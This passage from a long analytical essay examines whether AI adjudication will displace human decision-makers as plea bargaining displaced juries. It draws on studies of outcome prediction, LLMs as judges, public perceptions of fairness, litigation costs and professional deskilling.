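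Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of tried cases under certain conditions, such as when both sides have equal stakes. Most studies have found other win rates. But there is strong evidence for their more basic claim that tried cases are unrepresentative. When experts reviewed medical malpractice files, they found that 10% of the claims involving a medical error had gone to trial, compared with 23% of the claims without one.

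An even better test comes from the thirteenth century, when judges began to take jury verdicts in private prosecutions that the parties had already settled. Juries found 37% of those defendants guilty, against 82% in the cases that had not settled. Anyone who used the unsettled cases to predict verdicts in the settled ones would have greatly overestimated how often juries would convict.

Waldfogel's *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* suggests that this problem may grow as trials become rarer. As Klerman and Lee summarize it, plaintiffs' win rates were close to 50% where few cases went to trial and varied widely where many did. If plaintiffs win about half the trials for every kind of claim, researchers can learn little from the win rate about how strong the untried claims are. Klerman and Lee think researchers can still learn something from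 verdicts, partly because only about two-thirds of American cases settle, not the 99% that Priest and Klein assumed.

### How well software predicts results

Lawyers can already buy forecasts based on their own files. Stanford Law School's *Predict.Law* (2026) describes a meeting where the makers of one tool demonstrated software that takes up to a thousand pages of case documents, extracts the main facts in about ten seconds, and makes a prediction for a particular county. Daily Journal's *Lawyers embrace litigation analytics but still rely on human judgment* reports a 2026 survey in which firms increasingly used litigation data before a suit began. Neither source shows that the predictions are accurate.

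*Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how accurately case outcomes can be predicted. The researchers studied 102,721 civil cases from 12 states. They used a language model to extract information from each filing, then trained a statistical model to predict whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on the record at that point. The predictions were right 61% of the time, while always guessing "settlement" would have been right 45% of the time. Predictions that gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance were right 95 to 97% of the time, but only about one document in 20 produced such a prediction.

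More information helped mainly in cases that were already fairly easy to predict. The forecasts also did not become more certain as a case went on, once Lera and colleagues accounted for harder cases lasting longer. All the cases began by 2022, and newer models may read filings better. Some of the uncertainty may come from facts that only the parties know, which no model could find in public records.

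These forecasts also predict how a case will end rather than what a jury would decide. A plaintiff's "loss" includes a dismissal by a judge, and a third of the cases settled. Parties who rely on such a forecast therefore base their bargaining partly on judges' rulings and other people's settlements.

Forecasts of the U.S. Supreme Court look more impressive. Stiglitz trained a model that correctly predicted 82% of 56 cases from the term that began in October 2024, compared with 76% for a crowd of human forecasters, though the crowd did better on individual justices' votes. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four leading language models on the following term and found that the usual measures overstated their performance. Success with the Court also doesn't show that software can predict juries, because jurors are strangers who meet once and don't have the long public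 records of the nine justices.

### Forecasts need verdicts

Better forecasts lead to more settlements, which leave fewer verdicts for training later forecasts. Stiglitz thinks this problem could partly correct itself. As forecasts got worse, parties would misjudge their chances, more cases would go to court, and the new rulings would improve the data. But he sees no guarantee that the resulting balance would be healthy.

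The law also develops through cases that the plaintiffs seem likely to lose. Before the Supreme Court struck down school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954, Thurgood Marshall, who argued the case for the plaintiffs, doubted that the justices were ready. A model trained on earlier decisions would probably have predicted defeat. Plaintiffs who trusted that prediction might have settled or never sued, and the model's training data would then not have included the ruling that changed the law.

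Forecasts could also influence the decisions they predict. Chief Justice Roberts worried in March 2026 that ruling against a confident forecast might take a judge "a great deal of courage". If judges begin to follow forecasts, their rulings become worse evidence of independent human judgment. Jurors who have never seen the forecast can't be swayed by it, so their verdicts remain independent of it.

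A small number of jury verdicts could, in principle, keep a forecast of jury decisions reliable and tied to human judgment. Suppose juries would find for the plaintiff in 60% of claims of a certain type. Verdicts in about 370 randomly chosen claims would usually be enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points, and about 90 would be enough for ten points. These numbers would be almost the same for 10,000 claims as for a million. With a million claims, juries would need to decide only about one in 2,700 to reach 370 verdicts.

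Federal courts held only 1,182 civil jury trials of all kinds in 2025, or about 13 for each of the 94 districts. A county-level forecast for one type of injury may rest on very few recent verdicts. Adding older verdicts helps only if jurors' attitudes haven't changed.

More verdicts wouldn't solve the selection problem either. A thousand contested prosecutions in the thirteenth century would have given a precise estimate of about 82% guilty, but it would still have been wrong for the settled cases. Unless people decide a random sample of cases, a forecaster has to guess how untried cases differ from tried ones.

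### Appealing from software to a person

The same questions apply when software makes the first decision and people can appeal to a human. Gerard Lynch, a law professor whom Bibas quotes on guilty pleas, feared that fully decided criminal cases "may be too rare to serve as a meaningful check" on officials. Whether appeals would check software depends largely on how much they cost and how many people bring them, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

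Suppose software wrongly denies a woman a benefit. She has a 70% chance of winning an appeal to a human, which would cost her $300 in time and trouble. If the benefit is worth $1,000, she can expect $700 from appealing, so it is worthwhile. If it is worth $400, she can expect only $280, which is less than the appeal would cost. Nobody in her position would appeal over a benefit worth less than about $430. If software that drafts appeals cut the cost to $50, that threshold would fall to about $70, and people could challenge many more errors.

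Now suppose the agency cares only about money and spends $500 on each appeal it hears. When it wrongly refuses a $1,000 claim, it keeps the money unless the claimant appeals and wins.

| Share of wrongly refused claimants who appeal | Agency's average gain from each wrong refusal |
|---|---|
| 5% | $940 |
| 25% | $700 |
| 50% | $400 |
| 90% | −$80 |

The agency gains from its errors unless more than five in six of these claimants appeal. If only 5% do, a penalty could remove that gain, but it would have to be about $27,000 for each appeal the agency lost. Most officials care about more than money and would want to fix software whose decisions kept being overturned. But the example shows that such appeals can't be relied on to discipline an agency that is content with its errors.

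Appeals can correct far more errors when many people suffer from the same one and the agency has to fix it for all of them. If software misreads a rule and wrongly refuses 1,000 people, the chance that at least one will appeal is above 99%, even if each has only a 0.5% chance of doing so. One successful appeal could then fix all 1,000 cases. Courts can correct a shared legal error on a large scale, as they did in England when they quashed roughly 59,000 fare convictions. But if the software misreads one woman's medical letter, only her own appeal is likely to reveal the mistake.

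The share of appeals that succeed is hard to interpret because people who appeal, like people who go to trial, are not a random sample. A 50% success rate could mean that the software is wrong half the time, or that it is rarely wrong and most of the people who appeal have strong cases.

The appeal also has to produce an independent judgment. A reviewer who must decide before seeing the software's answer would be a better check than one who sees it first. But she would take longer on each case, and the longer wait would discourage some people from appealing.

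## What changes when the successor is a machine

Someone who appeals a software decision to a person assumes that a human decision is better, or at least different in a way that matters. We can't test that assumption against the jury's history, because juries lost their cases to other people: prosecutors, judges and the lawyers who negotiate pleas. Voters elect the chief local prosecutor in most American states. A judge who takes a bribe can go to prison, and the lawyers pay taxes and get divorced under the same laws as their clients. None of this is true of software, and that difference is the most obvious threat to premise 6.

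The people who gained power from the jury's decline are less accountable than this suggests. Many prosecutors run for reelection unopposed, federal judges serve for life, and arbitrators answer mainly to the parties who hire them. Plea negotiations happen in private, so voters rarely learn why a particular defendant got three years. But when a prosecutor's policy becomes unpopular, voters know who set it.

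### Who gains when software decides

Suppose a benefits agency replaces 200 officers with one program. Before, a director who wanted to refuse more claims had to get 200 people to go along, and some would have argued, delayed or talked to a journalist. Now she can do it by changing a setting. The officers' ability to resist was part of the implicit influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to erode. Their power goes to the director, much as the jury's went to prosecutors, but fewer people end up holding it.

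The vendor may gain too, because models that agree on the facts and the arithmetic can still recommend different things. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether a business should break a contract when a more profitable deal came along and it could fully compensate the other side. Every model correctly calculated that breaking the contract started to pay at about $2,001. GPT-5 then recommended it every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Rizner works for a company that sells legal software, and advising a business differs from deciding a case. Still, an arbitration service that relied on one of these models could change its results by switching supplier, without amending any rule.

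Whoever writes the model's instructions also has some power over its advice, but may not know how a given instruction will change that advice. When the researchers told the models to act as the client's attorney, Opus 4.1 recommended breaking the contract 24.4 percentage points more often, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it 21 points less often.

It's also possible that nobody gains the power to decide. The companies that built these models probably never decided how often a business should break its contracts, and the differences may be side effects of training the models to behave well in general. If an official handed such a decision to software, no person would be making it. When juries lost their role, other people took over their decisions.

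The precedent is therefore a fair guide if power passes to agency heads and suppliers, but a poor one if nobody holds it. That second possibility weakens the precedent more as a forecast of harm than as a forecast of displacement. Juries came to decide fewer cases because the people who ran the courts found deals cheaper and easier than trials, and an agency director can have the same motive to hand decisions to a program.

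The danger is in one respect greater than the precedent suggests, because a harsh prosecutor affects one district, while an equally harsh model in wide use would affect every agency that used it. But software is much easier to examine. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times with small changes, which they can't do with a district attorney. This makes software safer only if somebody runs the tests and has the authority to act on the results.

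### Judges who could become defendants

Even well-tested software under democratic control would lack what Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call role-reversibility. Their argument has four steps:

1. In a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be open to judgment under the same rules.
2. Jurors meet this condition best, because they are ordinary citizens who go back to ordinary life after the trial.
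3. Nobody can put software on trial or punish it.
4. Greater accuracy can't make up for this, because accuracy improves results, while the condition concerns the relationship between the judge and the person judged.

Courts already make exceptions to step 1. A juvenile court judge can no longer be tried as a 15-year-old accused of theft, and few people think this disqualifies her. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that it's enough for her to be subject to criminal law in general. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the condition much easier to meet.

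Jurors have often fallen short of the ideal in step 2. American courts kept women and Black citizens off most juries for generations, so many defendants faced jurors whom they could never have judged in turn. A wealthy juror is also unlikely to be charged with shoplifting. Professional judges and prosecutors are even further from the ideal, since they rarely become defendants and would know how to protect themselves if they did. In a plea bargain, a prosecutor largely decides the punishment and no ordinary citizen takes part.

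This makes the argument awkward to use specifically against AI. If role-reversibility requires a jury, American courts gave it up in most cases long before AI. If any human official is enough, then a prosecutor who offers a choice between five years and a possible life sentence also meets the requirement, which therefore protects defendants from very little. The argument works better if reversibility comes in degrees. Defendants lost much of it when prosecutors took over from jurors, and they would lose the rest if software took over from prosecutors.

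One objection to step 3 is that the state can still prosecute the people who design the software, and the software would apply the same rules to them as to everyone else. This is a real form of equality, but the designers never face a particular defendant and decide what should happen to him, so they don't have to imagine themselves in his place.

Step 4 is correct, but it is less decisive than it seems, because many people would probably agree with Huq and give up reversibility in exchange for a lower risk of wrongful conviction.

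### Cases that turn on contested values

Eric Alston of the University of Wyoming and William Lehr of MIT argue that some kinds of case limit what AI can do. Their paper *On (Human) Adjudication* describes three kinds of hard case, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026). Some cases are novel, such as whether a man asleep in a self-driving car is driving it. In others, the facts are clear but the legal standard is imprecise, as when a jury must decide whether driving 40 miles an hour on a wet road was careless. The third kind involves conflicting interests that have no common measure, such as a newspaper's freedom to publish and a defendant's chance of a fair trial.

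Alston and Lehr argue that software can weigh evidence only after somebody has chosen the values to weigh it by, and that in a hard case, choosing those values is the court's task. They think this will remain true however capable AI becomes. In their view, AI moves the political choice from the courtroom to the people who design and govern the system, rather than taking politics out of judging.

This is doubtful as a claim about what AI can do. A language model will produce an answer and a plausible justification for the sleeping driver even if nobody has entered a set of values beforehand. The claim about where the choice moves is more convincing, and Rizner's figures fit it well, since the models agreed on the sum and disagreed on what to do about it. Moving the choice could even be an improvement if a legislature debated it openly. If the choice is made inside a company's training process,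 nobody outside the company may know there was one.

Juries have traditionally decided many of the imprecise cases by asking what a reasonable person would have done. According to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026), the law professor Christopher Buccafusco and colleagues compared chatbots with people on such questions. The chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends in others.

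Even a chatbot that perfectly predicted the most common answer would differ from a jury. Suppose 80% of a community would call the driver careless and 20% would not. The chatbot would call him careless every time. Twelve jurors drawn at random would include at least one dissenter about 93% of the time, and the majority would have to persuade the dissenters or accept a hung jury. Most dissenters probably give way, but the majority has to explain its reasoning to them first.

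Another defense of human judges applies less well to juries. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that a court's power to bind people depends on reasons that a human judge has written and can defend. He thinks the output of statistical systems can't count as such reasons, however accurate it is. But an American criminal jury normally announces "guilty" or "not guilty" without explanation. If written reasons make a decision legitimate, a judge's summary judgment is more legitimate than a jury's verdict, and the decline of the jury may have been a gain.

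### The case for machine decisions

Many people who might get a decision from software have no prospect of a jury trial. In the Los Angeles debt cases, most defendants never responded, and the human alternative was about four minutes with a staff attorney. Software could question a defendant at midnight, in her own language, for as long as she wanted to talk. It could explain that the company sued too late and tell her what to file. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) calls automated arbitration predictable, efficient and "very cheap". The low price may matter most, because it would allow hearings over sums too small to justify paying a person to listen.

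Consistency also matters a lot to the people courts judge. Two tenants with the same lease and the same broken boiler should get the same result, but with human judges the result can depend on who hears the case. A tenant who can predict the ruling can also decide whether going to court is worth missing work. Software also has no reelection campaign, friendships with lawyers or travel plans that could affect its rulings.

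*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave the defendants in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, with those given by 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. Each model's sentences were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences typically were, which the study treats as a sign of greater accuracy.

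The finding about consistency is useful, but the one about accuracy is weaker. Suppose five judges give 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8, and they miss it by 2.4 years on average. A model that always gave 10 years would miss it by only 2, so it would count as more accurate than the judges. But its errors would add two years to every sentence, while the judges' errors partly cancel out across defendants.

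Models are not always consistent either. *LLMs on Trial* (2026) audited 16 models on 177,100 case descriptions, varying particular details to see whether the answers changed, and found widespread inconsistency and bias.

### Language models and judges on the same cases

In *Judge AI*, the best-known direct comparison of human judges with a language model, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the model a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal had four versions, which varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent.

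The judges responded more to how sympathetic the defendant was than to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as did law students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or telling it to consider sympathy. It sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but then treated them as legally irrelevant.

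*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Claude wrote and Posner and Saran lightly edited, concludes that departures from strict rules are an essential part of good judging. The experiment doesn't establish this. Sympathy helps an appealing defendant but hurts an unappealing one with the same legal argument. The human sample is also small, with only about eight judges per version.

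In a second comparison, the models and the judges had to decide which state's law applied to a dispute. Posner described the results in an April 2026 lecture, which the University of Chicago Law School reported in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Posner wasn't reassured, because law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

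The original experiment with human judges complicates this picture. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klerman (2023) gave some judges a fixed rule, which applies the law of the place where the injury happened. Others got a flexible standard, which applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Neither group favored the more sympathetic party, although both leaned somewhat toward plaintiffs. Judges given the flexible standard also tended to decide as the fixed rule would have required.

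The two experiments therefore disagree about whether judges bend the law out of sympathy. Katz and Zamir's much larger study supports the view that people weigh justice against legal rules more than models do, but the war crimes case alone is weak evidence that replacing judges would remove compassion from the courts. Some of the judges' inconsistencies in the other case may not be errors, because a flexible standard gives judges room to differ.

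Posner gave other reasons to doubt that AI will replace judges. Courts belong to a complicated hierarchy that would be hard to reproduce, and models learn from published opinions, which contain the official justification for a ruling but not always the real one. A model's stated reasons, like a judge's, may not be what produced its answer.

### Judging an AI by its opinions

Kieffaber (2026) compares the arrival of AI in court with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Kieffaber places the legal equivalent in 2024, when Judge Kevin Newsom asked why judges shouldn't use ChatGPT to find the ordinary meaning of words. The case was an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. Deep Blue proved itself by winning, but judging has no clear equivalent of a win, so it is less clear what would prove that software judges well.

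The law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a test for AI judges in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). Expert readers would compare opinions by software with opinions by human judges, without knowing which were which. If the software's opinions were at least as persuasive as an average judge's, Volokh would accept it as a judge, whether or not it understood anything in the human sense. He applied a similar standard to fairness. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes him as asking of AI judges "only whether they are at least as fair as human judges."

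Volokh's test has two advantages. It doesn't require knowing what goes on inside a machine, and it matches how people already evaluate human judges, which is largely by what they write. Software may be close to passing it. In a blind comparison by Salinas (2026), in which each law professor judged about 150 to 200 pairs of answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the human instructors 76% of the time on average. Those were teaching answers, but *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) tested draft judgments, and respondents rated chatbots above human experts on several points, including accuracy.

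But a persuasive opinion can be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had models take the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and experienced members of that body marked the results. The models got 72% of the facts right on average and under 40% of the legal reasoning. One complaint about their draft judgments was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models would probably do much better, and Volokh's expert readers would presumably read carefully. But those readers would also have to know the case file, or they could miss a fact that the software had left out of the opinion.

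*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes the more basic objection that anyone can put words on a page, but a legitimate interpretation of the law requires more. Volokh could fairly ask what else it requires. One possible answer is that the result should depend on the merits of the case, and we can test whether it does.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much the skill of an advocate sways a model acting as judge. They used 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Several models of varying skill wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups acted as the judge. A judge should respond to good arguments, but not so much that the better advocate always wins. Stronger advocates typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the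 judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time.

Suttle and Lillis then swapped the order in which the two sides appeared, which should make no difference. The winner changed in 11 to 18% of trials with the large commercial models and in 58% with the worst small model. Without any arguments, the large commercial models gave their usual answer 89 to 97% of the time, so randomness explains only part of these changes. The swap used the most unequal pair of advocates, and nobody ran the same test on human judges, who might also have been swayed by order.

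A good model can write a persuasive opinion for either side of a close case. Readers in Volokh's test would see only the opinion it wrote, so they would probably not notice that it could have argued the other side. A human judge can do the same, and Posner accepts that some cases are close enough to go either way. Even then, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### How fair people find AI judges

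Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, predicts that people will be less willing to accept an unwelcome decision from a machine than from a person, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (2026). Experiments partly support him. In 2022, Chen and colleagues had Americans read about a consumer dispute, a bail decision or a criminal sentence, and varied whether a human or an algorithm decided it. Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer.

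Other features of the process made up for some of this gap. Participants gave higher ratings when the person affected could speak at a hearing, even one held by an algorithm, and when the decision was easier to understand. An algorithm that offered a hearing could be rated as highly as a human who decided without one. Participants also seemed to prefer humans more because they thought humans were accurate and thorough than because they felt humans understood the person. If so, the preference could fade as people learn how accurate the software is. *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, a study of 4,250 participants by Henning and Langenbach, similarly found that giving reasons made decisions seem fairer whether a person or a machine had made them.

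The most worrying result is that adding a human reviewer has an even larger effect. In two further experiments with 7,651 people, Chen and colleagues (2026) had some participants read about a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision, after either a thorough or a brief review of the case. Even a brief review closed the fairness gap. Human review closed it fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) also found that people rated joint decisions by humans and AI much like human ones.

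Chen and colleagues call the resulting danger "human-washing", in which token review makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. Participants in these studies read about strangers and had nothing to lose. A man who had just been denied bail might care far more than they did about how long the judge spent on his file, but he would usually have no way to find out. Public opinion is therefore likely to be better at keeping a human signature on decisions than at keeping human judgment in them. The appeals court that criticized a trial judge's remarks about AI was also concerned with appearances, warning in a passage reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy that the public must not perceive judges as outsourcing their judgment.

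### Lay people, humans and public hearings

Arguments against AI judges often combine losses that have different causes. Some losses come from taking decisions away from ordinary citizens, some from taking them away from humans altogether, and some from deciding cases on paper instead of in open court.

| What people lose | Cause | Position in most American cases before AI | Could software supply it? |
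|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary citizens' views of what is reasonable | No lay people | Mostly gone | Only by imitation |
| A check by people whom the state doesn't employ | No lay people | Mostly gone | No |
| A decision-maker who lives under the same law | No human | Still there | No |
| One person to blame for a particular decision | No human | Still there | No, but people could blame whoever chose the software |
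| A chance to argue the case in person | No hearing | Mostly gone | Yes, to a machine |
| Evidence that outsiders can watch and question | No public hearing | Mostly gone | Yes, if the hearing is open |

The legal theorist Lon Fuller, whom Chen and colleagues discuss in their 2022 article, thought courts were distinctive because the people affected take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. If a machine couldn't respond to reasons, a hearing before it would be only a formality. The models that Suttle and Lillis tested responded to arguments, sometimes too readily. A tenant who argued her case to such a model could therefore change the result, which she can't do when a court rules against her by default.

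Software could also hold its hearings in public and keep a full record, so AI might restore some of what disappeared with trials. It couldn't restore the jury's independence from the state, because the state or a company would own the software. But a judge who rules on summary judgment has no jurors, live witnesses or spectators either. If software replaced that judge, an employee whose suit ends at summary judgment would lose the last person who had to look at her case and take responsibility for the result, though how much she lost would depend on how closely the judge would have looked.

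## Whether displacement can be prevented or reversed

AI also differs from plea bargaining because it could make trials cheaper to hold, whereas plea bargaining only made them easier to avoid. If high costs caused the decline in trials, lower costs might reverse it, in which case premise 6 would fail.

### The claim that AI will revive trials

Vital and Clark (2025), in *AI's Role in Reviving Texas Jury Trials*, argue that AI could help reverse the decline in civil jury trials. Both are litigators, and they blame the decline partly on the cost of discovery and pretrial motions. They report that software can already cut the hours spent reviewing documents by up to 70%. Language models can draft a brief in minutes, flag contradictions in a witness's testimony, and let lawyers rehearse jury selection without hiring consultants. A company that now settles because fighting would cost too much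 could then afford to fight. They don't expect AI to revive the jury trial on its own, but they think the next decade could bring a renaissance in Texas.

The economics of settlement gives them some support, because when trials cost less, a smaller disagreement about the likely outcome is enough to prevent a settlement. In the example of the supplier's $100,000 lawsuit, the supplier put its chance of winning at 75% and the customer put it at 50%, but they settled because a trial would have cost each of them $20,000. If AI halved that cost, the supplier would want at least $65,000 and the customer would offer at most $60,000, so they would go to trial.

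But most of the savings that Vital and Clark describe come before the trial. Once both sides have paid for discovery, they can't recover that money by settling. Cheaper discovery should let more suits get that far, but by then both sides have seen the same documents and are more likely to agree about who would win. An AI forecast would bring their estimates even closer. If it moved the supplier's estimate to 65% and the customer's to 55%, they would settle even if trials cost half as much.

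AI also makes it cheaper to end a case without a trial. An employer whose software drafts most of a summary judgment motion can afford to file one in more cases. If Hadfield is right that judges' rulings replaced the lost civil trials, cheaper motions could replace more trials. In criminal cases, cheaper preparation would not change the main deterrent to going to trial, which is the heavier sentence after conviction.

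Financier Worldwide's *Discovery disrupted* (2026) expects no dramatic rise in federal civil trials, even if document review becomes cheaper. Companies also fear bad publicity and unpredictable juries, and cheaper review addresses neither concern. The article reports that document review fell from 73% of spending on electronic discovery in 2012 to 64% in 2024, after law firms adopted an earlier generation of sorting software. Federal civil trials kept falling over those years. This counts against the theory that cheaper review will bring back trials, though it doesn't rule out a larger effect from better software.

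### How both sides could spend the savings

In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) doubt that AI will reduce the cost of winning a lawsuit. A client wants a result, such as a favorable settlement, and briefs and motions are only a means to it. The result often depends on whether her lawyers do better work than the other side's. If AI makes both sides more productive, each may have to produce more to keep up with the other.

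A standard economic model of contests shows how the savings could disappear completely. Suppose two companies are fighting over $100,000, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the pages filed. If a page costs $100 to produce, each company does best by filing 250 pages, which costs $25,000. If AI cuts the cost to $50 a page, each files 500 pages and still spends $25,000. Their chances are the same as before, but the judge now has 1,000 pages to read instead of 500.

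Real lawsuits are less extreme, because extra pages eventually stop helping and courts limit the length of many filings. Curl and colleagues accept that such limits could preserve some of the savings. They also exempt legal work that has no opponent, such as estate planning.

Their main precedent is the shift to digital documents. Discovery could have become cheaper, because a database is quicker to search than boxes of paper, but companies also began to keep far more documents. Each side could also raise the other's costs by demanding too much or by burying useful pages among useless ones. In a survey of the largest American companies, average litigation costs in bigger cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. A trade association of defense lawyers estimated that parties produced more than 1,000 pages in discovery for every page shown at trial.

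These figures fit the argument but don't prove it. Inflation explains about a third of the rise in costs, and the companies may also have faced more lawsuits. The page count comes from lawyers whose clients would benefit from narrower discovery. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to show what digitization caused. Their point about judges is more persuasive. Federal rules require discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case, so a judge can reasonably order more documents when each becomes cheaper to produce.

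There are early signs of the same pattern with AI. Shah and Levy found more docket entries per case, both with and without lawyers, and warn of an arms race between litigants. But for people without lawyers, the increase was almost entirely in simpler kinds of case, where entries in the first 180 days rose from 16.4 to 24.3, while in complex cases they stayed at about 19. The data also stop too early in each case to capture most discovery disputes.

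AI can also create new disputes between the parties. Financier Worldwide describes a suit against Shell in which the plaintiff's expert used AI to pick out relevant documents. Shell demanded the prompts she had used, and a magistrate judge ordered the plaintiff to hand them over, though the district court has put that order on hold.

Even if lawyers saved money, judges would still need time for the cases. Litigators told Karp (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases*, that courts set the schedule however fast lawyers work. According to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*, new filings rose from 571 to 678 per judgeship in the year to June 2026. Much of the backlog consists of motions. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts—Report on Civil Cases Pending More Than Three Years* lists 9,593 motions pending for more than six months at the end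 of March 2026, compared with 56 bench trials. If AI leads to more motions, the backlog will grow, and Curl and colleagues expect plaintiffs facing longer delays to settle on worse terms. Cheaper legal work could then reduce the number of trials.

The reply from Curl and colleagues is much weaker for agencies. A woman claiming a disability benefit usually faces no opposing lawyer who will answer her filing with a longer one. If software cuts the time an official needs to prepare for her hearing, the agency saves money that it could spend on more hearings. AI might therefore do more to preserve human decisions in benefits offices than in courts, provided the agency doesn't use the savings to cut staff.

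### Trial numbers since 2022

Federal civil trials have fallen by 21% since fiscal year 2022, the last before ChatGPT's release. The figures come from successive editions of U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*.

| Year to September | Civil jury trials | Civil bench trials | All civil trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,486 | 635 | 2,121 |
| 2023 | 1,406 | 687 | 2,093 |
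| 2024 | 1,244 | 571 | 1,815 |
| 2025 | 1,182 | 499 | 1,681 |

It's too early to say this refutes Vital and Clark. The median civil case that goes to trial takes almost 34 months to get there, so a suit filed when ChatGPT appeared would typically have reached trial around September 2025, just as the table ends. The 2022 total may also include trials that courts had postponed during the pandemic. It's hard to tell whether the trial rate has since recovered from the 0.4% for the year to September, because the mass closure of earplug cases makes that figure hard to compare with the 0.6% Financier Worldwide gives for calendar year 2025.

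Vital and Clark also suggest that lower costs could let lawyers take smaller cases in return for a share of the winnings. If that were happening, more plaintiffs should be arriving with lawyers. But Cohen-Sasson found that filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell slightly after ChatGPT's release, from an average of 31,654 a quarter to 30,637, and Shah and Levy describe them as essentially flat. So far, AI has mostly brought people without lawyers into court, and their cases rarely reach trial.

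England offers a more hopeful comparison. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil justice statistics quarterly* reports that county court claims, trials and judgments all increased in the last quarter of 2025. One quarter proves little, and English county courts decide many small claims at short, informal hearings without a jury. Still, the increase shows that the number of trials can grow with the caseload, at least where trials are short and simple.

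### Why lost trials are hard to bring back

People who stop holding trials get worse at them. Landsman (2004), in *So What?*, notes that federal judges averaged 39 trial events each in 1963 and a third as many in 2002. Young lawyers found it hard to get any trial experience, and some turned to consultants for advice that older colleagues used to give. When these lawyers became judges, they had less trial experience than their predecessors and few chances to gain more. Landsman argues that this undermines judges' confidence in trials, which would give them another reason to encourage settlements.

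According to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts––Civil and Criminal Trials Completed, by District*, federal courts held fewer than four jury trials, civil and criminal combined, for each of the 677 district judgeships in the year to September 2025. The 1963 figure suggests that judges could find time for more if the parties wanted them. Doubling the number of civil jury trials would add fewer than two per judgeship.

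Jurors are amateurs who serve once, so they have no skill to lose. A court can summon twelve people after a decade without trials, and they will be about as good as earlier jurors. Benefits officers and judges need practice, so their role would be harder to restore than the jury's.

The best evidence that automation weakens professional skills comes from outside the law. *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) cites a finding that pilots became worse at interpreting unusual data and keeping track of their position after autopilots arrived. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centers that had begun using AI to help doctors spot growths. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from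 28.4% before the centers adopted the tool to 22.4% afterward.

The Polish result is worrying because the doctors were experienced and the change took only months. But the study compared different patients at different times, so something other than AI may have caused part of the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a quick visual task, unlike weighing testimony. A judge who relies on AI summaries might lose the habit of reading a file closely, but the study can't show how quickly that would happen or whether a few weeks of practice would restore it.

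AI could also prevent people from ever learning the skill. Curl and colleagues point out that AI tends to take over the entry-level tasks that junior lawyers learn from. A court that let software draft its routine rulings might not notice the effect for 20 years, until it needed judges who had written such rulings themselves.

Budgets also make a decline harder to reverse. Federal judges stayed in their posts as trials became rare, so they could in principle hold more of them. An agency that replaced most of its 200 officers with software would have to recruit and train new ones before returning to human decisions. It would also have to find the money to pay them, probably after spending the savings on something else.

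The law can also adapt to a tool, an effect Crootof calls technological-legal lock-in. Human judges change their views as society changes, and new judges replace those who retire. A model trained on old decisions keeps reproducing them until somebody pays to retrain it. A human overseer may not help much, because her job is to catch exceptional errors, and if attitudes have shifted, the unfair results will be the ordinary ones. Crootof would require frequent updates and planned replacement of such systems, with a dedicated budget for both. She accepts that lock-in can be useful, since a society may want to make some protections hard to remove.

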